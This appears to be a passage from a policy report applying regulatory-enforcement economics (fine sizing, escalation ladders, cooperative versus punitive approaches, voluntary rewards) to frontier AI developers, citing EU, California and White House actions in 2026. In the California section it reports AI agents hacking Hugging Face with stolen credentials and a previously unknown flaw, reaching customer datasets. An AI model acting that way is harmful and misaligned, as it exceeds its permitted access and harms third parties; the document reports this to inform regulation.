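Companies often comply with pollution rules even when violating them would be cheaper. *Regulatory dealing*, an economics paper, describes this puzzle in the enforcement of Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and a company that it does pursue can expect a penalty much smaller than the cost of compliance.

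The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and the puzzle is now named after him. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects one group rarely and is lenient about violations, while it inspects the other often and fines it more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules goes into the strict group and can leave only by passing inspections. It therefore faces a period of closer scrutiny as well as the fine, and the threat of a longer stay in the strict group can persuade it to comply when the fine alone would not.

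*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested this system on people in a laboratory. Participants' compliance changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts, and Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to ordinary errors of judgment. *Regulatory dealing* offers another account, in which the agency deliberately tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere.

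Norwegian enforcement records suggest that Harrington's puzzle may partly disappear when minor and serious violations are considered separately. Officials seldom fined anyone, and serious violations were fairly rare, as in the puzzle. But minor violations were common, and officials mostly let them pass, while firms faced a credible threat of harsh punishment for serious ones. Averaging the two together hides that threat and makes firms appear to comply for no reason.

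A fine can also make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for a delay of ten minutes or more. The average number of late pick-ups at these centres rose from 8 a week to about 16. When the centres abolished the fine twelve weeks later, late pick-ups did not fall, and averaged about 19 a week in the last month of the study. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

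Many readers conclude that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late, and that the fine made them feel they were paying for a service instead. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before, they didn't know what the centre might do if they were late too often, and it might have expelled the child. Parents inferred from the fine that $3 was the worst that could happen, and they still remembered this after the centre abolished the fine.

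Other evidence suggests that a fine's effect depends on its design. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a fine for late parents that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained the burden on staff. It had no comparison group and introduced all these features together, so nobody knows which of them mattered. In later online surveys, people who imagined themselves in the Israeli parents' position said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, though they may not behave that way in practice.

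The guilt explanation applies poorly to a large company, which doesn't have to face a teacher it has kept waiting. Some of its engineers may feel guilty about neglecting safety, but a manager could ease that guilt by telling them that the company has budgeted for the fine. The information explanation applies rather well, because a developer's lawyers who had vaguely feared something terrible could worry less after seeing a statute with a $1 million maximum. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks court orders as well as money, so the statutory maximum isn't the worst that can happen, but a company might plan as though it were.

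The paper mills complied more after fines that were small for a company, while the Israeli parents came late more often after theirs, probably because the two groups expected different consequences for the next violation. A mill that saw a neighbour pay $9,000 learned that officials had begun to punish violations and might punish the next one more severely, whereas the parents learned that nothing worse would follow. A small fine can deter a company if the company expects harsher penalties later.

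### The break-even rule

A regulator can't count on a company reading a small fine that way, so it should work out how large a fine would deter even a company that cares only about money. If a company gains *b* by skipping a safety step, and the regulator catches and punishes it with probability *p*, then a fine of *F* carries an expected penalty of *pF*. The fine deters the company only if *pF* is greater than *b*, so *F* must be greater than *b* divided by *p*.

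Suppose a developer could gain $200 million by skipping the tests that its safety framework promises and releasing a model four weeks early. The tests might cost only a few million, so most of the gain would come from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the fine must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.25, or $800 million, to deter the developer.

| Fine | Amount | Expected penalty if the chance of punishment is 25% | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
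|---|---|---|---|
| State maximum for one first violation | $1 million | $250,000 | Not even 100% is enough |
| 3% of a $5 billion turnover | $150 million | $37.5 million | Not even 100% is enough |
| 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $75 million | 67% |
| 3% of a $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | $375 million | 13% |

The state maximum fine is too small by a factor of 200, even if the company is certain to be caught. It could deter the company only if a court counted the skipped tests as more than 200 separate violations, or more than 800 if the chance of punishment were 25%.

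A cap based on turnover works much better for a big company, but it depends on past sales rather than the gain from the violation. A young company with modest revenue and the best model on the market could gain a great deal from four weeks' lead. Shimshack and Ward similarly argue that the mills' fines, which look trivial beside their revenue, should be compared with the extra profit from exceeding the limit in a particular month. An AI regulator could use a company's sales forecasts and launch plans to estimate the gain, and should have the power to demand them.

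Bad publicity lowers the fine that the regulator needs. If punishment would also cost the company $300 million in lost customers and staff, a fine above $500 million is enough. Delay raises the fine needed. The mills waited more than five months on average between a violation and a fine, and a dispute over an AI company's tests could easily last three years. A company that discounts future payments at 10% a year would treat an $800 million fine due in three years as about $600 million today, so the delayed fine would have to exceed $1.06 billion to have the same effect as $800 million now.

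The break-even rule doesn't show whether the tests are worth the delay. To account for that, economists usually set the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of punishment, so that a company skips a step only when its gain exceeds the harm. Suppose the chance of punishment is one in four. If skipping the tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 billion disaster, the expected harm is $500 million and the fine should be $2 billion. If the expected harm is only $20 million, the fine should be $80 million, and the company would launch early and risk the fine.

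That second result is less sensible than it looks, because most of the developer's $200 million came from its rivals and society gained much less than the company did. Nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster with much confidence, either. For tests that the law or the regulator considers essential, it is safer to base the fine on the company's gain and aim to deter every violation.

### Where the arithmetic fails

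A company can't pay a fine larger than its assets. Fining a developer for skipping a test reduces this problem, because $800 million is a small fraction of what a catastrophe would cost, and the government can collect it before anyone is hurt. But if the developer in the example has only $400 million, raising the legal maximum from $800 million to $8 billion would make no difference. To deter it, the regulator would need at least a 50% chance of punishing it, or a penalty other than money.

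Regulators and courts also seldom impose the maximum. The 217 mills committed 423 recorded violations between 1988 and 1996 and received 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000. If the European Commission typically fined companies a tenth of what the law allows, a developer with $50 billion in turnover would pay $150 million. That is less than the $200 million it gained, so the violation would be profitable even if the company were certain to pay the fine. Legislators could instruct officials to start from the estimated gain and to explain publicly any fine below it.

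Fines also penalize the wrong people, because shareholders pay them while executives, who may have left by the time the fine arrives, make the decision to skip a test. An executive who expects a $5 million bonus for launching before a rival will weigh it against the chance of losing the job, and may hardly think about a fine of 3% of turnover. Shareholders can correct this by linking executives' pay to compliance, but they may not want to because they also profit from early launches.

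Personal penalties seem best suited to deterring lies. A mill employee who intentionally misreported discharges could go to prison, which Shimshack and Ward consider a strong reason to trust the mills' figures. An AI law could similarly require an executive to sign each report on a model's tests and face personal punishment for a knowingly false statement. Personal liability for a mistaken judgment about risk would be much harder to defend. It would fall on safety staff trying to answer a difficult question, and the best of them might refuse the job.

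### Daily penalties, lost profits and halted releases

A daily penalty works well for a violation that continues after the regulator has found it, such as a refusal to hand over records or fix a fault. The chance of punishment for each further day is then close to 100%, so the penalty only has to exceed the daily gain, which in the example is $200 million ÷ 28, or about $7.1 million. Legislators could also count each day that an untested model stays on sale as a separate violation, but at the state maximum of $1 million, 28 days would cost the company only $28 million.

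Taking away the profit from a violation can't deter on its own, because a company that keeps $200 million if it escapes and gives back $200 million if it is caught can't end up worse off than if it had complied. Adding this penalty to a fine helps a little. When the chance of punishment is 25%, the fine needed falls from $800 million to $600 million, because the company also loses its gain. But the regulator would have to prove how much profit the early launch brought, and a developer that is spending heavily to win customers may truthfully say that it made none.

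Of these penalties, only an order to halt or withdraw a release can prevent harm directly. The regulator also doesn't have to estimate the company's gain in dollars. If a week off the market costs the company about as much as a week's head start earned it, then to deter a rushed launch, the withdrawal has to last longer than the head start divided by the chance of punishment. For a four-week head start and a 25% chance, that is more than sixteen weeks. Such an order would hurt a start-up with little cash as much as it would hurt a large company, and executives who had rushed a launch would lose the head start they wanted.

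An order to withdraw a model would hurt customers as well as the company. Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model, and their complaints would make officials reluctant to issue the order. Gujarat's regulator rarely threatened closure except at the dirtiest plants. A mistaken order would also do much more damage than a mistaken fine, which the government can refund. A short halt before release is easier to justify than a long withdrawal afterwards, because nobody relies on the model yet. If people can download the model and run it on their own computers, only a halt before release works, because no order can recall the copies.

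## Choose between a cooperative and a punitive approach

A regulator that can fine a company or halt a release can punish the first breach it finds, or it can explain the problem and give the company time to fix it. In the 1990s many American states tried the gentler approach to pollution. *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement* (Rechtschaffen, 1998) describes a "compliance first" strategy in which states preferred persuasion to penalties and often cut inspections. In Virginia, a 1996 audit criticised the state for doing little about companies that kept breaking the rules in serious ways. According to one investigator, officials there cooperated with companies instead of enforcing the law.

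Rechtschaffen accepted some criticisms of deterrence-based enforcement but thought the states were abandoning it too quickly. He recommended a system based on deterrence that includes the best features of cooperation. Most studies that compare the two approaches fit that advice, but there are few of them, and their definitions of cooperation vary.

### Friendly officials at chemical plants

The most favourable evidence for cooperation comes from American chemical plants that discharge wastewater. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, asked managers about seven features of their dealings with regulators and gave a plant one point for each cooperative answer. A plant earned a point if:

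- the manager called the relationship generally cooperative
- the officials always treated the plant fairly
- the plant usually dealt with the same official
- it had never taken a disagreement to that official's supervisor
- it had never asked a politician for help
- it dealt with state officials, who were closer by, and not federal ones
- it would always let inspectors in unannounced

The study compared these scores with how often each plant audited its own compliance between 1999 and 2001. The typical plant did one audit a year, and some did one every week. One extra point on the scale was associated with about 24% more audits.

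In this study, Earnhart and Glicksman measured self-audits rather than discharges. They chose audits because other research, including a 2014 paper by Earnhart and Donna Harrington, had linked more frequent audits to better compliance with discharge limits. The evidence that cooperation made rivers cleaner is therefore indirect.

Managers at 97% of the plants called their relationship with the regulator generally cooperative, and only 2% of plants scored three points or fewer. The study therefore compares very good relationships with fairly good ones. All the plants remained subject to inspections and fines, so the study can't show what would happen if officials gave up punishment.

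A well-run plant might also audit itself often and get along with its inspectors because it has little to hide. Some of the seven points depend more on the plant's conduct than on the regulator's. Earnhart and Glicksman tested for this problem and found no sign of it, but with 215 plants and no random assignment, their tests can't rule it out. Their results on inspections are puzzling too. Plants audited themselves less after a federal inspection, which might mean that federal inspectors were heavy-handed, but the whole sample had only about nine such inspections a year. In some versions of the analysis, plants audited themselves more after an enforcement action.

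Earnhart and Glicksman also review several studies that favour a more punitive approach. Kathryn Harrison found in 1995 that pulp and paper mills complied with water pollution rules significantly less often in Canada, where regulators mostly cooperated, than in the United States. Raymond Burby compared state programmes to control urban soil erosion and concluded that the best performers tended to be highly coercive. Other differences between the countries or states may help explain these results, but the studies at least compare regulators who really behaved differently.

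Another result, from Burby and Robert Paterson in 1993, may be the most useful for AI. They found that cooperation improved compliance much more for performance standards, which set a goal and leave the method to the company, than for specification standards, which prescribe exactly what it must do. This is plausible because a company may need to discuss how to meet a difficult goal, but has less to discuss when it is told to install a particular device. Frontier AI laws contain both kinds of standard. Developers and officials have plenty to discuss when a performance standard requires a model to be isolated well enough, but very little when a developer misses a fixed deadline for a report.

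### Advice without penalties

Washington State offers a closer comparison between help and punishment. Its Department of Labor and Industries sends both inspectors, who can fine an employer, and consultants, who point out hazards and impose no penalty. It also runs the state's workers' compensation insurance, so researchers could link each visit to later injury claims.

Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003), in *Workplace health and safety regulations*, found that claims fell by roughly 20% at factories and other fixed workplaces after an enforcement inspection, compared with about 7% at similar workplaces that had no visit. They detected no extra improvement after a consultation.

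Employers invite the consultants, so the two groups differed from the start. An employer that asks for help may already be careful, which leaves less to improve, or may have just had a bad accident. The study therefore doesn't prove that advice is useless, but it weakens the case for relying on advice alone, especially with frontier developers, which usually know more about their models than the officials advising them.

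Officials can also weaken their position by reducing penalties. In *The Relative Efficacy of Coercive and Cooperative Enforcement Approaches*, Glicksman and Earnhart describe a 2013 newspaper investigation into long-term health risks at American workplaces, which suggested that OSHA might have lost leverage by cutting fines in the hope that employers would cooperate. The head of OSHA told the reporter that companies can take a "catch me if you can" approach if complying costs more than the penalty.

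These results are easier to reconcile if we separate an official's manner from the penalties a firm faces. The chemical plants dealt with polite, consistent officials who could still punish them, whereas Washington's consultants imposed no penalties and Virginia's regulators seldom punished anyone. Telle's Norwegian inspectors, whose audits worked, were in between, because they punished only firms that ignored a warning.

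### How nursing-home managers took threats

Threats can also provoke the people who receive them. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite interviewed the managers of 410 Australian nursing homes about how likely the government was to catch and punish a breach, and how much the punishment would hurt. They compared the answers with how well each home met the government's standards of care. Homes whose managers expected heavier or more certain punishment complied hardly any better than the rest.

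*The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) found that averaging across managers had hidden two opposite effects. A stronger threat of punishment went with better compliance among calm managers, as Becker would predict, but with worse compliance among more emotional ones.

Their *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, from the same year, looked at the inspectors instead. Homes tended to improve when inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated the staff with respect. Compliance got worse after visits from inspectors who treated staff as bad people, and also after visits from tolerant inspectors who let faults pass.

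A nursing home is small enough for its manager's temper to affect the whole organisation, whereas a frontier developer would pass a threatening letter to lawyers who handle such letters routinely. The finding may still apply to a founder who controls the company and takes criticism personally, or to safety researchers who feel that officials treat them as suspects. The researchers matter more than the founder because a regulator depends on them to explain what the logs mean. Officials can be courteous to them without losing anything, provided the penalties stay in place.

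### Why cooperation needs a threat behind it

John Scholz explained in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) why the two approaches depend on each other. He modeled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. A company can make a genuine effort or do the minimum. A regulator can overlook technical breaches at a company that is trying, or enforce every rule strictly.

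The table gives invented yearly costs for an AI company, in the spirit of Scholz's game.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company makes a genuine effort | $4 million | $10 million |
| Company does the minimum | $1 million | $7 million |

Strict enforcement is expensive for an honest company because the company's openness gives officials a list of small breaches to punish. The company saves $3 million by doing the minimum, whatever the regulator does. The regulator also has reasons to be strict, since it can win easy cases against an open company and can't get results from an evasive one otherwise. If they deal with each other only once, both will act selfishly, and the company will pay $7 million while the public gets little safety. If both cooperated, the company would pay $4 million and the public would get more safety.

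Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the regulator is flexible if the company made a genuine effort the year before, and strict if it didn't. A company that cheats for one year saves $3 million. To win back the regulator's trust, it must then make a genuine effort under strict enforcement, which costs $10 million instead of $4 million. The extra $6 million is more than the company saved by cheating, so it does better to cooperate throughout.

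That calculation assumes that the regulator always notices cheating. If it notices only a quarter of the time, the company's expected loss falls from $6 million to $1.5 million, and cheating is profitable. To deter it, the regulator would have to catch the company more than half the time, or demand more than two years of genuine effort before relaxing again. A cooperative regulator therefore needs inspections as much as a punitive one does.

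The company must also care about next year. If it thinks a rival's launch will settle who leads the market, it may count next year's costs at half their value or less, and then even certain detection would not deter it. This is the main reason to doubt that Scholz's bargain would hold in a race between AI developers. The bargain is helped by the fact that there are only a handful of developers and the same officials will deal with each of them many times. But governments change and attorneys general face elections, so a company may doubt that a future official will honour the bargain.

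### Testing the enforcement ladder

The enforcement ladder applies Scholz's logic with more steps. It is hard to test because researchers have to know how the regulator responded to each company over time.

*Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker, 2009) tested Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation using a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite had combined the idea that the regulator should match its severity to the company's conduct with the idea that it should treat people respectfully and try to repair the harm, and the paper separated them. The survey gave limited support to the theory. Businesses reported both their own behaviour and the regulator's, so a company that felt well treated might have described both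 favourably.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of American air pollution, provides much stronger evidence for escalation. The Environmental Protection Agency labels some plants with repeated or serious violations "high priority violators", and they face closer scrutiny and much larger fines until they fix the problem. Blundell and colleagues modeled how each plant decides when to invest in pollution controls, given what it expects the regulator to do next, and fitted the model to the enforcement record.

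When the model simulated a regulator that ignored plants' histories but kept the same overall level of fines, pollution damage was 164% higher than under escalating fines. A regulator that treats every plant alike directs much of its punishment at plants that had one bad month, while a plant that puts off buying equipment year after year pays no more for its tenth violation than for its first. Under escalation, that plant also has to consider that a violation now will raise the fines for later ones.

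The 164% figure depends on the model, since no one has observed what happens when escalation is abolished. It also comes from plants where officials can see most violations and known equipment can often fix them. Still, it supports Harrington's explanation of why plants comply when fines are small, and is a good reason for AI laws to base penalties on a company's record. New York and Illinois do this crudely, by setting a higher maximum penalty after the first violation.

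An enforcement ladder for AI can't always start at the bottom. The regulator can respond to a late report with a phone call, but a company that lets a dangerous model loose on the internet should face more than a warning, even the first time. The regulator could choose the first step by how dangerous the breach was, and each later step by how the company responds. It should also say in advance what response it expects. For example, it might ask for the complete logs of an incident within ten days and a tested repair within thirty, and move up a step automatically if the company misses either deadline. Without such deadlines, the two sides can easily end up arguing about whether the company was cooperating.

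### The EU's first requests for information

The EU has started with a cooperative approach. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been "very cooperative" until then. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, so he saw this directly, though his clients benefit from a friendly regulator.

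Each letter was headed "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated its importance. The AI Office now expects developers to have the required documents ready, and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties to test for and reduce severe risks. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on the models. In Scholz's game, these channels should raise the chance that the office notices a company doing the minimum.

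We can learn little from the cooperative first year about whether cooperation works, because the Commission had no power to punish anyone during that time. Article 101 of the AI Act now allows it to fine developers even at the first step, if they ignore a request for information or answer it misleadingly.

The Act also has a useful step between talks and penalties. If a developer of one of the most powerful models offers during talks to reduce a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The developer avoids a fight, and the Commission can enforce the promise. This approach fits the evidence fairly well, provided that somebody later checks whether the developer kept the promise.

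### From investigation to lawsuit in California

California moved much faster, after a serious security incident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face. Boone reports that, according to the company, its models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The state says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, Xinhua reports.

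California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later, on 16 November.

The lawsuit relies on two general laws that are much older than frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and the state argues that the testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. Bonta's office had in effect taken the first step in escalating enforcement earlier, when its *California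 AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* told AI companies that legislators wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that it would reach new forms of deception.

The state probably chose older laws because SB 53 did not cover the hack. Those laws let it act without waiting for the legislature, but a judge will have to decide whether testing a model can be a nuisance at all. Other developers also can't learn from a nuisance statute how well they must isolate a test.

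The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 losses of control, but $5 billion if it counted one per defendant for each of a million Californians who had relied on a misleading promise.

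Court orders may matter more than fines. The state has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Such an order could lead to better isolation of tests, which no fine can guarantee. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Economists make the same argument about externalities.

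In the complaint, the California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered the subpoenas with a little public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI describes its conduct very differently. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published reports on the hack, notified the affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing more cases. It also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. The court has not yet decided whose account is right.

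If OpenAI withheld what investigators needed, Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend moving quickly from a subpoena to a lawsuit. If it was cooperating in good faith, other developers will learn from the lawsuit that cooperation brings little benefit. OpenAI could also have been unusually open with the public while giving investigators too little, since published reports don't necessarily answer a subpoena. A deadline and a list of required records would have made it much easier to judge whether OpenAI cooperated.

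The case also depends on whether OpenAI's failures were choices or oversights. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the warning signs, which could mean either. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that months before the attack executives had pressed for faster testing and staff concerns about security had gone unheeded. If that is accurate, some of the failure was a choice, and a penalty could change the company's future choices. For any signs that nobody noticed, the remedy is better monitoring, which a court order could require.

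No single regulator controls the whole ladder of penalties. Duball reports that a nonprofit legal group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the hack under a state computer fraud law. Florida's attorney general had already sued the company in June over alleged harm to consumers. California could offer to hold back its penalties if OpenAI fixed the problem, but it couldn't promise that the other plaintiffs would do the same. The reward for cooperating is therefore smaller than in Scholz's game, and company lawyers will advise managers to say less.

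### The White House accord and the demand for binding rules

The federal government chose to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

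In December, the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but they help much less in judging whether its controls are effective, and a company that misses one risks only embarrassment.

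Two weeks before the signing, twenty organisations had asked the Senate for a different approach, in which the government would set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. The signatories of their letter, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called earlier voluntary commitments a step forward but argued that these extend only as far as the companies allow. They also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal rules.

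The accord has defenders outside the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

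Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord a start, and its text leaves open that its steps might later become law. It would be reasonable as the first in a series of escalating steps. It probably meets one of the conditions that Short and Toffel found favourable, which is that the promise is made without an explicit threat. It doesn't meet the other, close monitoring by regulators, because the companies hire their own monitors. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

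The dispute over the accord is mainly about whether the rules should bind companies, and much less about how gently officials should enforce them. A government could make audits compulsory and still enforce the requirement patiently, as the EU has begun to do. Most of the evidence for cooperation comes from studies of places with binding rules, and none of these studies shows that a friendly regulator can do without a law. The chemical plants with friendly inspectors had legal limits on their discharges, and Norwegian importers who received only a warning had still broken the law.

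Voluntary promises may also become enforceable without action by Congress. California's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. A company that falsely told customers it had met the White House commitments could face a similar claim. That would give the commitments some legal force in California, but lawyers would have another reason to keep them vague.

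### Whether anyone would stop a model

The most severe enforcement step against a frontier developer is an order to stop training, using or selling a model. The threat of such an order deters only companies that believe officials would issue it. The table shows the most severe step each government has taken so far and what it could still do.

| Step | European Commission | California | US federal government |
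|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and promises | A cooperative first year; the Code of Practice | A legal advisory on existing laws | The voluntary accord of September 2026 |
| Demand for information | Requests since 24 August 2026 | Subpoena on 30 September 2026 | None in the accord |
| Order to fix a fault | Available since 2 August 2026 | Sought in the November lawsuit | None in the accord |
| Financial penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus repayment and surrender of profits | None in the accord |
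| Stopping a model | The Commission can ask for withdrawal or recall and fine a refusal | Only through a court order | Proposed in a stalled Senate draft |

The EU's top enforcement step is backed by a limited penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the stated penalty for refusing is the same fine of up to 3% of turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover, a fifth of it from Europe, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about eight weeks of European sales. If the company expected the dispute to last a year, it might prefer to keep selling and pay the fine. Most large companies would hesitate to defy the Commission openly, but the fine alone wouldn't ensure that they obeyed.

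President Trump's promises make any federal threat against AI developers less credible. On the day he signed the accord, he said, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. He also described competition with China as a race with no second place. A future president could think differently, but a developer planning next year's releases has little reason to fear a federal order.

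A regulator need not assume that every halt would ruin a developer. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But OpenAI chose when to halt, and a company will resist much harder if a regulator orders it to stop when a rival is about to launch.

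In Gujarat, officials often threatened to close the dirtiest plants, and those plants accounted for almost all the improvement when auditors began to report honestly. The threat probably worked because officials reserved it for extreme violations, where few people would object, and made it often enough for plants to expect it. AI regulators can also reserve their harshest step for extreme violations, but there are too few developers for them to build a reputation through dozens of closures.

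Regulators could build a credible threat by starting with smaller restrictions. An order might cut a single experiment off from the internet, suspend the internal use of one model, or delay one release until the company repeats a test. Each would delay the company's work by days, would not affect ordinary customers, and would be easy to reverse if officials were wrong. A judge or minister who would never shut down a product used by millions might well sign an order to pause one experiment. After a regulator had paused a few experiments, and let each resume once the company had fixed the fault, a threat to hold back a whole release would be much easier to believe.

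## Decide which rewards to offer

A government can also reward safety with tax credits, public contracts, legal protection, official honours or lighter inspection. Rewards have a practical advantage over fines because a company that wants a reward must itself provide evidence that it deserves one. To fine a company, the regulator must find and prove a violation, often against the company's resistance. How useful the company's evidence is depends on what it must do to qualify for the reward.

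| What earns the reward | Older example | Example for AI | How a company could earn it without lowering risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a programme | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct | Signing the EU's Code of Practice | Sign and change nothing |
| Having a management system | OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs | Legal protection for publishing a safety protocol | Write good procedures and ignore them |
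| Spending money | Tax credits for research | A tax credit for safety research | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Achieving a result | Insurance premiums that fall with a firm's injury claims | A contract that depends on unannounced tests | Hide bad results, or train the model for the test |

Any of these rewards can appear to work because it attracts companies that already performed well. If factories in an industry average four injuries a year per hundred workers, and only those averaging two apply for a safety award, the winners will have half the industry's injury rate even if the award changes nothing. To learn whether the award reduced injuries, researchers must compare the winners with similar factories that did not apply, or track the winners from before they applied.

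### Joining a programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The cuts were measured against 1988 levels, so reductions made before the programme began counted towards the targets. In a 1999 study, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited the programme with part of the decline in releases, but later re-analyses reached different conclusions about how much would have happened anyway. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) treated 33/50 as a test of programmes that offer no specific reward for taking part. Whatever its effect on releases, the programme is therefore poor evidence about tax credits or contracts.

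Responsible Care offered companies a better reputation. The public's opinion of the American chemical industry had worsened through the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded by requiring every member to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices.

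The code set no pollution targets for members. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described this approach as gentle persuasion with no threat of punishment behind it.

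King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members up to 1996. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Because members might have differed in ways the data didn't capture, King and Lenox also compared each company with its own record. The difference was then no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is stronger evidence that the code did little good than that it did harm.

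A later analysis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the reasons companies join. It used pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether the company would be a member. If local politics in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to join, for example, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership didn't reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% compared with similar plants. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the next, which may not always be true.

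The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

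Self-interest could explain why the code might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a voluntary code helps companies do what is already in their interest. Frontier developers might use one to share ways to prevent theft of their models, because theft would hurt their own businesses. They would have less reason to use it to reduce risks that fall mainly on other people.

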